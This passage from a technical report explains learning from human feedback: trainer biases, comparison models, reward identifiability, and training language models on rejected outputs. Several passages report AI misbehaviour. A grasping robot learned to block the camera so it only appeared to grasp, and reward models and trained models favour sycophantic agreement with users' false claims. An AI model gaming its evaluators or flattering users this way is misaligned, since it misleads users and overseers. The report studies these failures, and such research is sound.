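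Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found a similar preference when 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could use the mouse at any moment to send her a value between −1 and +1. On average, 69.8% of the values were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so her improvement doesn't explain the preference. Some said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

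The learner's appearance may matter too. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), the ratio of positive to negative feedback that participants gave on a robot's movements varied with how cute they found the robot. Loftin and colleagues had found no significant difference between people training a dog, a robot, a snake and an arrow. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but this difference was not significant either. If appearance does affect feedback, what a household robot learns about its owner's silence may not hold for a cuter robot with the same owner.

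People can also change their habits during training. In the first volunteer study, about 7% of sessions began as reward-focused and ended as balanced. One participant deliberately ignored the dog's early mistakes because it was new to the task, but punished later ones, so silence after a mistake went from normal to unusual. I-SABL, however, assumes that the trainer's habits stay the same.

A robot might avoid some of these problems by measuring reactions that people don't choose to express. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain, as feedback. Its robots followed the ideal path more closely than robots with only sparse rewards, and with feedback from several people they did about as well as robots with a detailed reward. The signal remained useful even when the computer decoded it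 less accurately.

### Feedback about the next action

Standard reinforcement learning applies feedback to what the agent has just done. But 15 of the 18 people who taught Sophie praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. That makes sense only as advice to pick it up, even though the instructions called the messages feedback. The algorithm credited the praise to Sophie's previous action, such as turning towards the shelf.

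People sometimes give negative feedback on an action before it happens. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of someone who sees a dog inching towards a steak and calls out before it takes a bite. Similarly, if a household robot picks up a cup and turns towards the stove, its owner may say "no" to what it is about to do. A robot that applies the penalty to its last completed action would learn not to pick up cups.

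Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) concluded from work with a robot and a computer game that negative feedback concerns both what the learner has done and what it should do next. In an earlier paper with Hoffman, they had proposed that a robot respond to punishment by undoing its last action. Suppose the kitchen robot hangs the cup on the hook and its owner says "no". If the robot treats this as an ordinary penalty, it lowers its estimate for the hook and goes on to its next job, leaving the cup where she doesn't want it. If it undoes the action, it takes the cup down and can try another place immediately. The owner can also see that her "no" had an effect, which might encourage her to use it again. Undoing works for actions that can be reversed, such as picking up, putting down and turning, but not for those that can't, such as baking eggs in their shells.

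### A sign rather than an incentive

Ordinary reinforcement learning also assumes that people set their rewards and punishments so that an agent does best by behaving as they want. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption. Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house, on a grid of nine tiles. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with "doing nothing" in the middle.

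If people use feedback to signal which steps are right, they may reward each step along the path. A dog that wants as many treats as possible would then walk back and forth on the path and never enter the house. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate steps, and 36 of the people created at least one such loop with a net reward. One six-step loop that led back through the garden gave the dog an average reward of 1.20, where a single response could be worth at most 1.

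People did not fix the problem when they saw its effects. In a later experiment, 180 people trained learners of two kinds. Some learners treated feedback as evidence about which steps were right, and others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but only the first kind learned to enter the house reliably. The reward collectors exploited the treats they got on the way, and their trainers did not cut back on treats any more than the other trainers did. The task was not too hard, because simulated teachers who rewarded only the final step and punished missteps had successfully trained every type of learner.

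These loops depend on praise. If a teacher objected to every wrong step and was otherwise silent, no loop could earn more than 0, and a dog that avoided all punishment would end up in the house. Using only "no" would therefore remove the conflict between signalling and incentives, but only if the teacher judged steps. In the first experiment, 16 people instead approved of any step onto the path, even one away from the house. If they had only been able to say "no", they would have objected to the garden and left a dog free to pace the path forever.

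People also seem to interpret other people's punishments as messages. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. *Punishment*, a conference abstract on the same question, adds that people sometimes prefer punishments that impose no loss on the person punished. Such a punishment would have no effect on a learner that only minimises its losses.

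### The same action, a different response

Feedback can also depend on how well the learner usually behaves. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people taught a dog that improved according to a fixed program, whatever they did. Their rewards for the same correct steps fell by about 0.05 a day, averaging about 0.43 by day 12. A learner that treated these numbers as an ordinary reward would learn that the steps had become less valuable, when its trainers had simply come to expect them.

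*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), by MacGlashan and colleagues, presents an algorithm for feedback of this kind, called COACH. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the learner's current policy:

advantage = value of the action − average value under the current policy.

In the kitchen, if the stove is worth −8, the table −4 and the drying rack −2, a robot that uses the stove 90% of the time and the table 10% averages −7.6. The table's advantage over that average is +3.6, so an owner who objects only when things get worse says nothing about it. Once the robot uses the rack 90% of the time and the table 10%, the average rises to −2.2 and the table's advantage falls to −1.8, so she now says "no" to the table.

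If the robot had treated her earlier silence as a sign that the table was right, it might have stayed there. If it instead takes into account that she compares each action with its usual behaviour, it can infer that the table is better than the stove but worse than the rack. When an owner's standard rises with the robot's performance, her objections and silences partly rank the wrong places, which an ordinary violation flag doesn't do.

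### Punishments that no longer arrive

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem, called *avoidance learning*, in animals. In a standard experiment, a dog stands in a box with a low barrier across the middle. A light comes on, and a few seconds later the floor on the dog's side gives a shock. At first, the dog jumps over the barrier after the shock starts. With practice, it jumps as soon as the light comes on. It then rarely gets a shock but keeps jumping, even though the only result of each jump is that no shock comes.

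According to psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer's two-factor theory, the dog first learns to fear the light, then to jump because jumping ends the fear. The critic in the pole-balancing experiment works in a similar way. Suppose it predicts −0.8 when the light is on and 0 on the far side of the barrier. With no shock and γ = 0.9, a jump produces an internal signal of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.8 = +0.8, so the learner becomes more likely to jump.

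One objection to Mowrer's theory is that experienced animals keep jumping after they have stopped showing much fear. The critic's predictions may explain this. After many successful jumps, the light no longer leads to a shock, so the prediction rises to 0 and the internal signal fades, but nothing has weakened the preference for jumping. Rats can also learn to press a lever that makes shocks less frequent, even with no warning light to escape from. Pressing the lever lengthens the expected time to the next shock, much as a good push lengthened the expected time to the pole's next fall.

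If the experimenter disconnects the shock, the dog may not find out, because it always jumps. The kitchen robot has the same problem if its owner replaces the stove with a cupboard. It will keep avoiding that corner, and it can't tell from her silence about other places that she no longer minds it going there.

Avoidance learning is evidence that punishment can teach an animal what to do instead, contrary to a common claim. The dog learns a specific response from shocks and their absence, without treats. But the box offers few alternatives, and a frightened dog is likely to try jumping anyway. Rats quickly learn to avoid a shock by running away, but they learn much more slowly to avoid it by pressing a lever, and some never do. The psychologist Robert Bolles attributed this difference to the defensive reactions each species is born with. In this report's terms, these reactions are part of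 the animal's prior, and it learns little from the shock about a lever it seldom presses when afraid.

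## What comparisons reveal about a goal, and what they leave open

The people who trained virtual dogs lowered their rewards as the dogs improved, so the same score meant different things on different days. A comparison avoids this problem, because the person only has to choose the better of two attempts. Choosing one attempt also means rejecting the other. Suppose the household robot's owner watches one recording in which the cup ends up on the drying rack and another in which it ends up on the table. If she picks the rack, she has rejected the table, but she hasn't necessarily approved of the rack.

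### From comparisons to a reward

A widely used way to learn from such choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a reward r and predicts that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. This is the two-option case, with β = 1, of the formula for noisily rational choice that robots can apply to pushes and stops.

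To fit the rewards, the learner starts every option at 0 and adjusts after each choice. It raises the winner's reward by a step size times (1 − P), where P is the probability it had given to that choice, and lowers the loser's reward by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the owner's first choice of the rack over the table moves the rack to 0.5 and the table to −0.5. P is now 0.73, so if she chooses the rack again, each reward moves by only 0.27. If she prefers the rack 73% of the time in the long run, the upward and downward adjustments balance when the difference between the rewards is about 1. The learner can also predict choices between options it has never seen compared. If she prefers the rack to the table 73% of the time and the low shelf to the rack 88% of the time, the reward differences are about 1 and 2. They add up to about 3, so the learner predicts that she will prefer the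 shelf to the table 95% of the time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied comparisons to deep neural networks, after earlier researchers had used them on small problems. The system runs three processes at once. A policy acts in a simulated world and is trained to maximise the predicted reward. People watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices from the sum of the rewards in each clip. The model assumes a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so the predicted probability of any choice never exceeds 95%.

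Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned it from about 900 comparisons. A person spent less than an hour making these, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and judged the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

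It would be very hard to teach a robot to do a backflip by only telling it "no" when it fails. The robot starts with random movements, so every early attempt fails and would get the same "no", which carries almost no information. A rater who compares two failed attempts can still pick the one that comes closer to a backflip. Each choice provides at most one bit of information, but the robot can learn from it without first landing a backflip by accident.

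### The missing zero

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. If the rack is worth 1 and the table 0, the owner should choose the rack 73% of the time, and the same is true if they are worth −99 and −100. Comparisons can therefore rank all eight places in the kitchen without showing whether any of them is acceptable. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and shift them to an average of zero.

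Their raters had two other buttons, but neither solved this problem. If a rater marked two clips as equally good, the system recorded half a win for each, whether both showed perfect flips or both showed falls. If the rater marked them as impossible to compare, the system discarded the pair.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that comparisons determine the learned reward only up to an added constant. With language models, raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so that constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A dangerous answer to one question may therefore score higher than an excellent answer to another.

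A robot that has to put the cup in one of the eight places only needs to know which place ranks highest. But if the robot could also keep the cup in its gripper and ask for help, or if a language model could decline to answer, the learner has to know whether the best option it has found is better than doing nothing.

One solution is to include an empty fragment of behaviour in the comparisons, since its total reward is 0 by definition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider raters who compare fragments of any length, including empty ones, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the owner prefers the empty fragment to a cup on the stove 88% of the time, the stove is worth −2. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, however, raters never saw an empty clip, and a constant added to every step's reward cancels out when both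 clips have the same length.

The other solution is to ask whether each result is good or bad. Suppose the owner answers "good" with probability σ(r − t), where t is her standard. Each label then compares the result with an imaginary option that is just acceptable, and setting t = 0 supplies the missing zero. If she calls the rack good 27% of the time and the stove 5% of the time, their rewards are about −1 and −2.9, so the learner can tell that both are unacceptable and that the stove is worse. But if she answers perfectly consistently, she always calls both places "bad", and her labels show only that both are violations, not which is worse.

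Good/bad labels also depend on a standard, t, that may change from day to day or rater to rater. In a comparison the standard cancels out, since (r(A) − t) − (r(B) − t) = r(A) − r(B). Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some tasks, and just as useful for learning.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Collecting more comparisons reduces the learner's uncertainty, but some reward functions predict exactly the same choices, and no amount of data can separate them. Skalse and colleagues worked out which ones remain for several kinds of evidence. Besides adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, a designer can change a reward function by *potential-based shaping*. Every state s gets an arbitrary number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

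r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Skalse and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with a 1999 proof that this change never alters which policies are best, in any environment.

Suppose the robot carries a cup from the sink past the table to the low shelf, receives a reward of 10 for putting it there, and has γ = 0.9. From the sink, the route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the table has a potential of 5 and the other places have 0, the move to the table adds a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The move to the shelf then gives 10 − 5 = 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the total is still 9. The robot gains nothing by going back and forth, because returning to the sink has a reward of −5, which after discounting cancels the 4.5 it gained. Anyone who read the shaped reward function might think the owner wanted the robot to visit the table, though the robot would behave just as before.

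Adding a constant to every reward is a kind of shaping. If the potential is −10 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the formula adds 1 at every step. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of 0, so the last step receives 10 instead. A plain bonus of 1 for each step lacks this larger final reward, so it can change the best policy.

The table summarises what Skalse and colleagues found for unlimited data in a single environment. "Noisy" means that people err more often when two options are close in value, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

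| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point; rewards for moves that no run can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | At least the above, and scale |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles between whole runs | The same shaping, unreachable moves and scale, and nothing else |
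| The policy of a noisily rational person | Any shaping; how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| The policy of a perfectly rational person | Every change that leaves the best actions the same |

A rater who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. An owner who never errs will always choose the shelf over the rack and the rack over the stove, whether the rack is nearly as good as the shelf or nearly as bad as the stove. From her choices alone, the robot can't decide between taking the cup to the rack and an action that gets it to the shelf half the time and to the stove the other half. If the shelf is worth 10 and the stove 0, this gamble is worth 5 on average, but the rack could be worth 9 or 1. If an owner errs more often when two options are close in value, the robot can estimate the gaps between them from how often she errs.

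This advantage depends on errors of that kind. If she presses the wrong button 27% of the time out of inattention, she chooses the better option 73% of the time in every pair, and the learner infers a reward difference of 1 for every pair. Even with the right kind of error, the learner has to know how reliable she is, because halving β and doubling every reward gives the same predictions.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless when every candidate reward function leads to the same result in the intended use. Noisy comparisons of whole runs are enough to compute the best policy for the environment they came from. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most other kinds of evidence also suffice, except error-free comparisons in environments where chance plays a part. They caution that real training may not find the best policy, in which case how a reward function ranks the other policies also matters.

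A new environment can make the ambiguity harmful. In one kitchen, when the robot pushes a cup along the counter, the cup stops at the left end half the time and at the right end the other half. The true rewards are 4 on the left and 6 on the right, so a push is worth 5 on average. A robot that learns from the owner's policy might infer 0 and 10, which also average 5. In another kitchen the counter slopes, and the cup stops on the left 90% of the time. A push is now worth 4.2 under the true rewards but only 1 under the learned ones. If some other action is worth 3, the robot wrongly chooses that action over pushing the cup.

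Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large for actions whose results differ between the two environments, as long as rewards can depend on where an action leads. Comparisons of recorded runs avoid this error because the rater sees where the cup stopped, but they provide no information about moves the robot couldn't make in the old kitchen. If the new kitchen has a dishwasher, the robot's estimate of the reward for putting a cup in it comes from its prior.

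### Learning from several environments

A change of environment can also supply the missing evidence. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity about the units of reward from ambiguity caused by observing an agent in too few situations. They regard the first as harmless, since behaviour doesn't depend on whether rewards are in dollars or cents. The second disappears if the learner can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments.

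In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, but less. Adding walls can force the agent to choose between them. If it goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the learner can work out roughly how much the agent values each square.

Amin and Singh give a fast method for a learner that can rearrange the environment freely. In the kitchen, the learner would first offer the owner pairs of places and keep the winners, narrowing eight candidates for the best place to four, then two, then one. It would find the worst place in another three rounds. For each of the other six places, it would then ask the owner to choose between that place for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. With the graded penalties from the first section (−1 for the low shelf, −2 for the rack, −8 for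 the stove), the rack lies six-sevenths of the way from the stove to the shelf, so the owner should take the gamble only if its chance of the shelf is above 86%. The learner can locate this point to within 1% by halving the range of possible chances seven times, and it can test all six places in parallel. The method takes 13 experiments in all, and this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

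Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic, and also study a learner that can only choose where to put walls in a maze. In simulations with rewards of up to 10 points, the best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 points on its worst square. The estimates improved when the learner chose further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

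*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a related result for agents that sometimes choose every action but choose better ones more often. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the agent's policy provides only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Cao and colleagues show that the remaining 10 numbers, one per state, correspond to the value of being in each state, which the learner can choose arbitrarily.

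They prove that the learner can recover the rewards up to a constant if it sees the same agent act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. A second discount factor helps because the main difficulty is separating immediate rewards from later ones. If someone walks to the table, she may like being there or may be on her way to the shelf. If she still walks to the table when she cares much less about the future, she probably likes the table itself. With a real owner, the nearest equivalent would be to watch her both in a hurry and at leisure, assuming her goals stay the same. Watching her after she moves house could also show whether she uses the low shelf for her child's sake or because it is close to the sink.

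### Goals and errors

The identifiability results all assume that the learner knows how a person's goal leads to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R).

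For every planner p, there is an opposite planner −p that does with R what p would do with −R. A person with planner −p and reward −R therefore behaves exactly like one with planner p and reward R. If p is perfectly rational, the person with planner −p wants the opposite of what the other person wants and always acts in the way that gets the least of it.

The same problem affects the interpretation of a "no". A rational owner who wants cups kept off the stove says "no" when the robot puts one there. So does an owner who wants cups on the stove but always objects to what she wants. Taking the robot to other houses doesn't help, because they would behave alike there too. In the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability β, the probability of choosing A over B is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), and reversing the signs of both β and r changes nothing. The learner infers that rejected options are worse only because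 its designers assumed that β is positive.

The learner can't rule out the perverse owner by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and two minus signs add very little to that length. If they add 3 bits, and the learner halves its prior for every extra bit, it will favour the rational owner by 8 to 1. These odds will never improve, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

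Some explanations may be even simpler than the true one. The owner might have no goal and say "no" by reflex, or her only goal might be to say what she says at each moment. A program for either needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this probably makes the program longer. They do show that if the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy the learner follows, some reward function compatible with the owner's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

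The practical difficulty arises with owners who are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly perverse. Suppose the owner says "no" whenever the robot uses the high shelf. She may dislike having cups there, or she may wrongly believe that the shelf is loose. Both explanations fit every "no", but only the second implies that she would be glad to learn the shelf is solid.

Armstrong and Mindermann call for *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, rather than concluding that preferences are unknowable. People routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. The simplest one in use is noisy rationality, which takes β to be positive. This rules out the perverse owner, but it treats mistakes as random, so it goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly.

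Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans and colleagues modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with people's preferences. Suppose the owner values clean dishes in the morning at 6 and a quiet evening at 4, but halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. When the robot offers to wash up this evening, she compares 3 for clean dishes with 4 for quiet and says "no". After many such evenings, a robot that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she cares little for clean dishes. But if it asks on Monday about Tuesday evening, both values are halved, so she compares 3 with 2 and says "yes". A robot that allows for her impatience can explain both answers with one set of preferences.

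Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first attempt, starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to systematic errors. All these methods depend on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of human rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

### When raters prefer agreement

A learner that mistakes people's errors for part of their goal will reproduce those errors. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping. The raters had chosen the clips that looked better to them. In this case the researchers could improve the raters' judgement by adding thick white lines to the image to help them estimate depth.

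In language models, the best-known case is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether human choices encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of comparisons and had a language model label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these labels. It was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

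Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one of them. They checked which answers the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, preferred. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each endorsement for persuasiveness from 4,096 attempts.

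Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. In the standard method, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(b × reward),

where the reference model is the model before this training, and b measures how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose the reference model endorses a false claim 20% of the time, and endorsements score 1 point higher than corrections. With b = 1, the trained model endorses the claim 40% of the time, and with b = 2, 65% of the time. If the reference model almost never endorses the claim, training has little to amplify.

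They trace the difference in reward to the raters' choices between an endorsement and a correction. The difference depends on the average log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the endorsement. Winning a majority of comparisons is therefore not enough to give endorsements a higher average reward. Suppose raters choose an endorsement over nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. The log-odds are +0.41 for each of the first nine and −4.6 for the last, so the average is slightly negative. Weak optimisation then makes the model a little less sycophantic, even though raters preferred the endorsement in nine of the ten pairs.

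To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

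Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give a reason not to blame the raters too much. Agreeing with the user is often correct, so they used an automated grader to judge both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, how often it was less agreeable, and the gap between the two in percentage points.

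| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

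The gaps are small overall, and many of the positive ones involve valid claims, where agreement was deserved. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. When users are right, "agree with the user" and "tell the truth" lead to the same answer, so both goals fit the comparisons. Only false claims can distinguish the two goals, just as only a rearranged maze could show whether the agent valued square y.

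The last column also shows how much the bias depends on who makes the choice. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconceptions those prompts contain. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users do this, fits the idea, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Cheng, who wants to train models on prohibitions instead, argues that sycophancy is built into comparisons and that no amount of preference data can remove it. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that different raters and instructions can at least make it much weaker.

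Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with the 1-point advantage, the penalty is 1 point, which returns the rate of endorsement to the original 20%. They proved that this is the smallest possible change to the trained model, but haven't tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training. To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable detector of agreement. They also need to know which of the users' claims are false, and the comparisons don't contain that information.

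## Training language models on rejected outputs only

False claims are easier to detect in mathematics than in conversation, because a program can check a final answer against an answer key. Developers can therefore label as many of a model's wrong answers as they need with almost no effort. Several groups have trained language models on such rejected outputs alone. Some improved nearly as much as models trained on both right and wrong answers, while others began to produce nonsense.

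### What a penalty does to the next token

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a number, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. To get a token's probability, it raises e to the power of that token's logit and divides the result by the sum of these powers for all possible tokens, as in the formula for noisily rational choice.

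Suppose the model is partway through a solution, and its next token could be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model picks A, and the finished answer is wrong. Training then gives every token in the answer a reward of −1, including the harmless ones.

Zhu and colleagues derived how this penalty changes the logits. The logit of a penalised token with probability p changes in proportion to −p(1 − p). The logit of any other token, with probability q, changes in proportion to +pq. The changes are −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 for A, 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 for B, and 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 for C. The table shows the result of a step of size 1.

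| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (penalised) | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.11 |

About 86% of the probability taken from A goes to B, although the penalty contains no information about whether B is right. If the model had rescaled the probabilities of B and C, as the kitchen robot did after a "no", B would have received 75%. The penalty therefore strengthens the model's existing preference for B over C. A probability of one in a million would rise only to about 1.07 in a million, so if the right token starts that low, penalties like this will almost never lead the model to produce it.

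The factor 1 − p makes the change small when the model is nearly certain. If A had started at 99%, the same step would have lowered it only to 98.98%. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a wrong solution still consists mostly of correct grammar and ordinary phrases, which training should leave alone. They contrast it with an *entropy bonus*, a common way to keep a model's outputs varied, which makes likely tokens less likely and unlikely ones more likely, whether or not they make sense. However, the factor also means that training lowers the probability of a mistake only slightly when the model is confident in it.

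### Removing rejected outputs from a reference model

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) starts from a target distribution instead of a penalty. The target is the distribution of the reference model (the model before the current training), with all rejected outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If A, B and C are now complete outputs and people reject A, the target probabilities are 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C.

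The usual way to reach such a target is to raise the average log-probability, log p, of accepted outputs. This seems impossible for a learner that has only rejected ones. But let r be the share of the reference model's outputs that people reject, here 0.6. Then

average over all outputs = (1 − r) × average over accepted + r × average over rejected,

and rearranging gives

((1 − r)/r) × average over accepted = (1/r) × average over all outputs − average over rejected.

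A learner that maximises the right-hand side also maximises the average over accepted outputs, even though it has no outputs labelled as accepted. The last term is the penalty, which makes rejected outputs less likely. The term before it is highest when the trained model matches the reference model, so it keeps the two similar. Apart from a constant, this term is the negative of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

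The derivation assumes that every output people don't reject is acceptable, just as a robot may assume that its owner's silence means approval. If people overlook some bad outputs, the derivation wrongly treats those as acceptable, and the robot can make the same mistake.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/r with an adjustable weight, β. For a given β, the best possible model gives each output the probability

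(β × reference probability − share among rejected outputs) / (β − 1).

With β = 1/0.6, or about 1.67, this is exactly the target. With β = 2, the model stays closer to the reference, and A, B and C receive probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 1, the formula fails because A's numerator is negative (0.6 − 1 = −0.4), and no best model exists. The logarithm has no lower limit, so lowering A's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the score as much as lowering it from certainty to one in a thousand. Training can therefore keep lowering A's probability indefinitely, which also damages other outputs because they share the same network.

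Experiments confirmed that training on rejections alone requires the reference term. In one set of tests, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run. The policy proposed four actions in each situation, a separate network ranked them, and training used only the two worst, which counted as rejected. This worked well when β was above 1, but without the reference term the policy quickly collapsed. Training on the two best actions instead worked at every value of β they tried. For rejections alone they generally used β = 2, which is also the value the derivation gives when half of the outputs are rejected.

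These rejections contained more information than ordinary violation flags. An action was rejected if it ranked in the worse half of its group, so the standard rose as the policy improved. The network that ranked the actions had also learned to predict the task's full reward.

The same paper reports a test on recordings of a robot that had to pick up and stack objects. The recordings contained 140,000 attempts, many of them bad. A network trained on all the attempts labelled the steps in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. The reference term was imitation of all 140,000.

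| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Accepted steps and imitation | 26 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Rejected steps and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted steps, rejected steps and imitation | 93 |

Imitation alone copied the failures along with the successes, and there were too few accepted steps to learn from. Adding the rejected steps kept the robot from imitating many of the failures. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect strong, and they note that it may be weaker in more natural data. The result of 77 also depends on the good attempts among the 140,000, from which the robot learned how to stack.

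When a language model trains only on rejected outputs, the reference model supplies the positive examples. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human comparisons marked the two worst as rejected. Gemma learned from the rejected answers alone if β was high enough, but it learned faster from accepted and rejected answers together. Training on both also led it to exploit flaws in the reward model sooner, and its answers then became worse according to GPT-4, an independent judge.

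Distributional Dispreference Optimization, which Duan and colleagues published in 2024, also needs human labels only for bad answers. It uses answers that the model generates itself as anchors, and trains the model to widen the gap between these and the rejected ones. The anchors work similarly to the reference term, directing the probability taken from rejected answers toward sensible ones.

### Mathematics with penalties only

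Zhu and colleagues tested penalties without any reference term. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, which they trained on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. In each round, the model attempted 1,024 problems eight times each, and a program checked the final answers. For penalties-only training, they kept only the wrong answers and scored each −1, while for rewards-only training they kept only the right answers and scored each +1. They also trained models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses both right and wrong answers.

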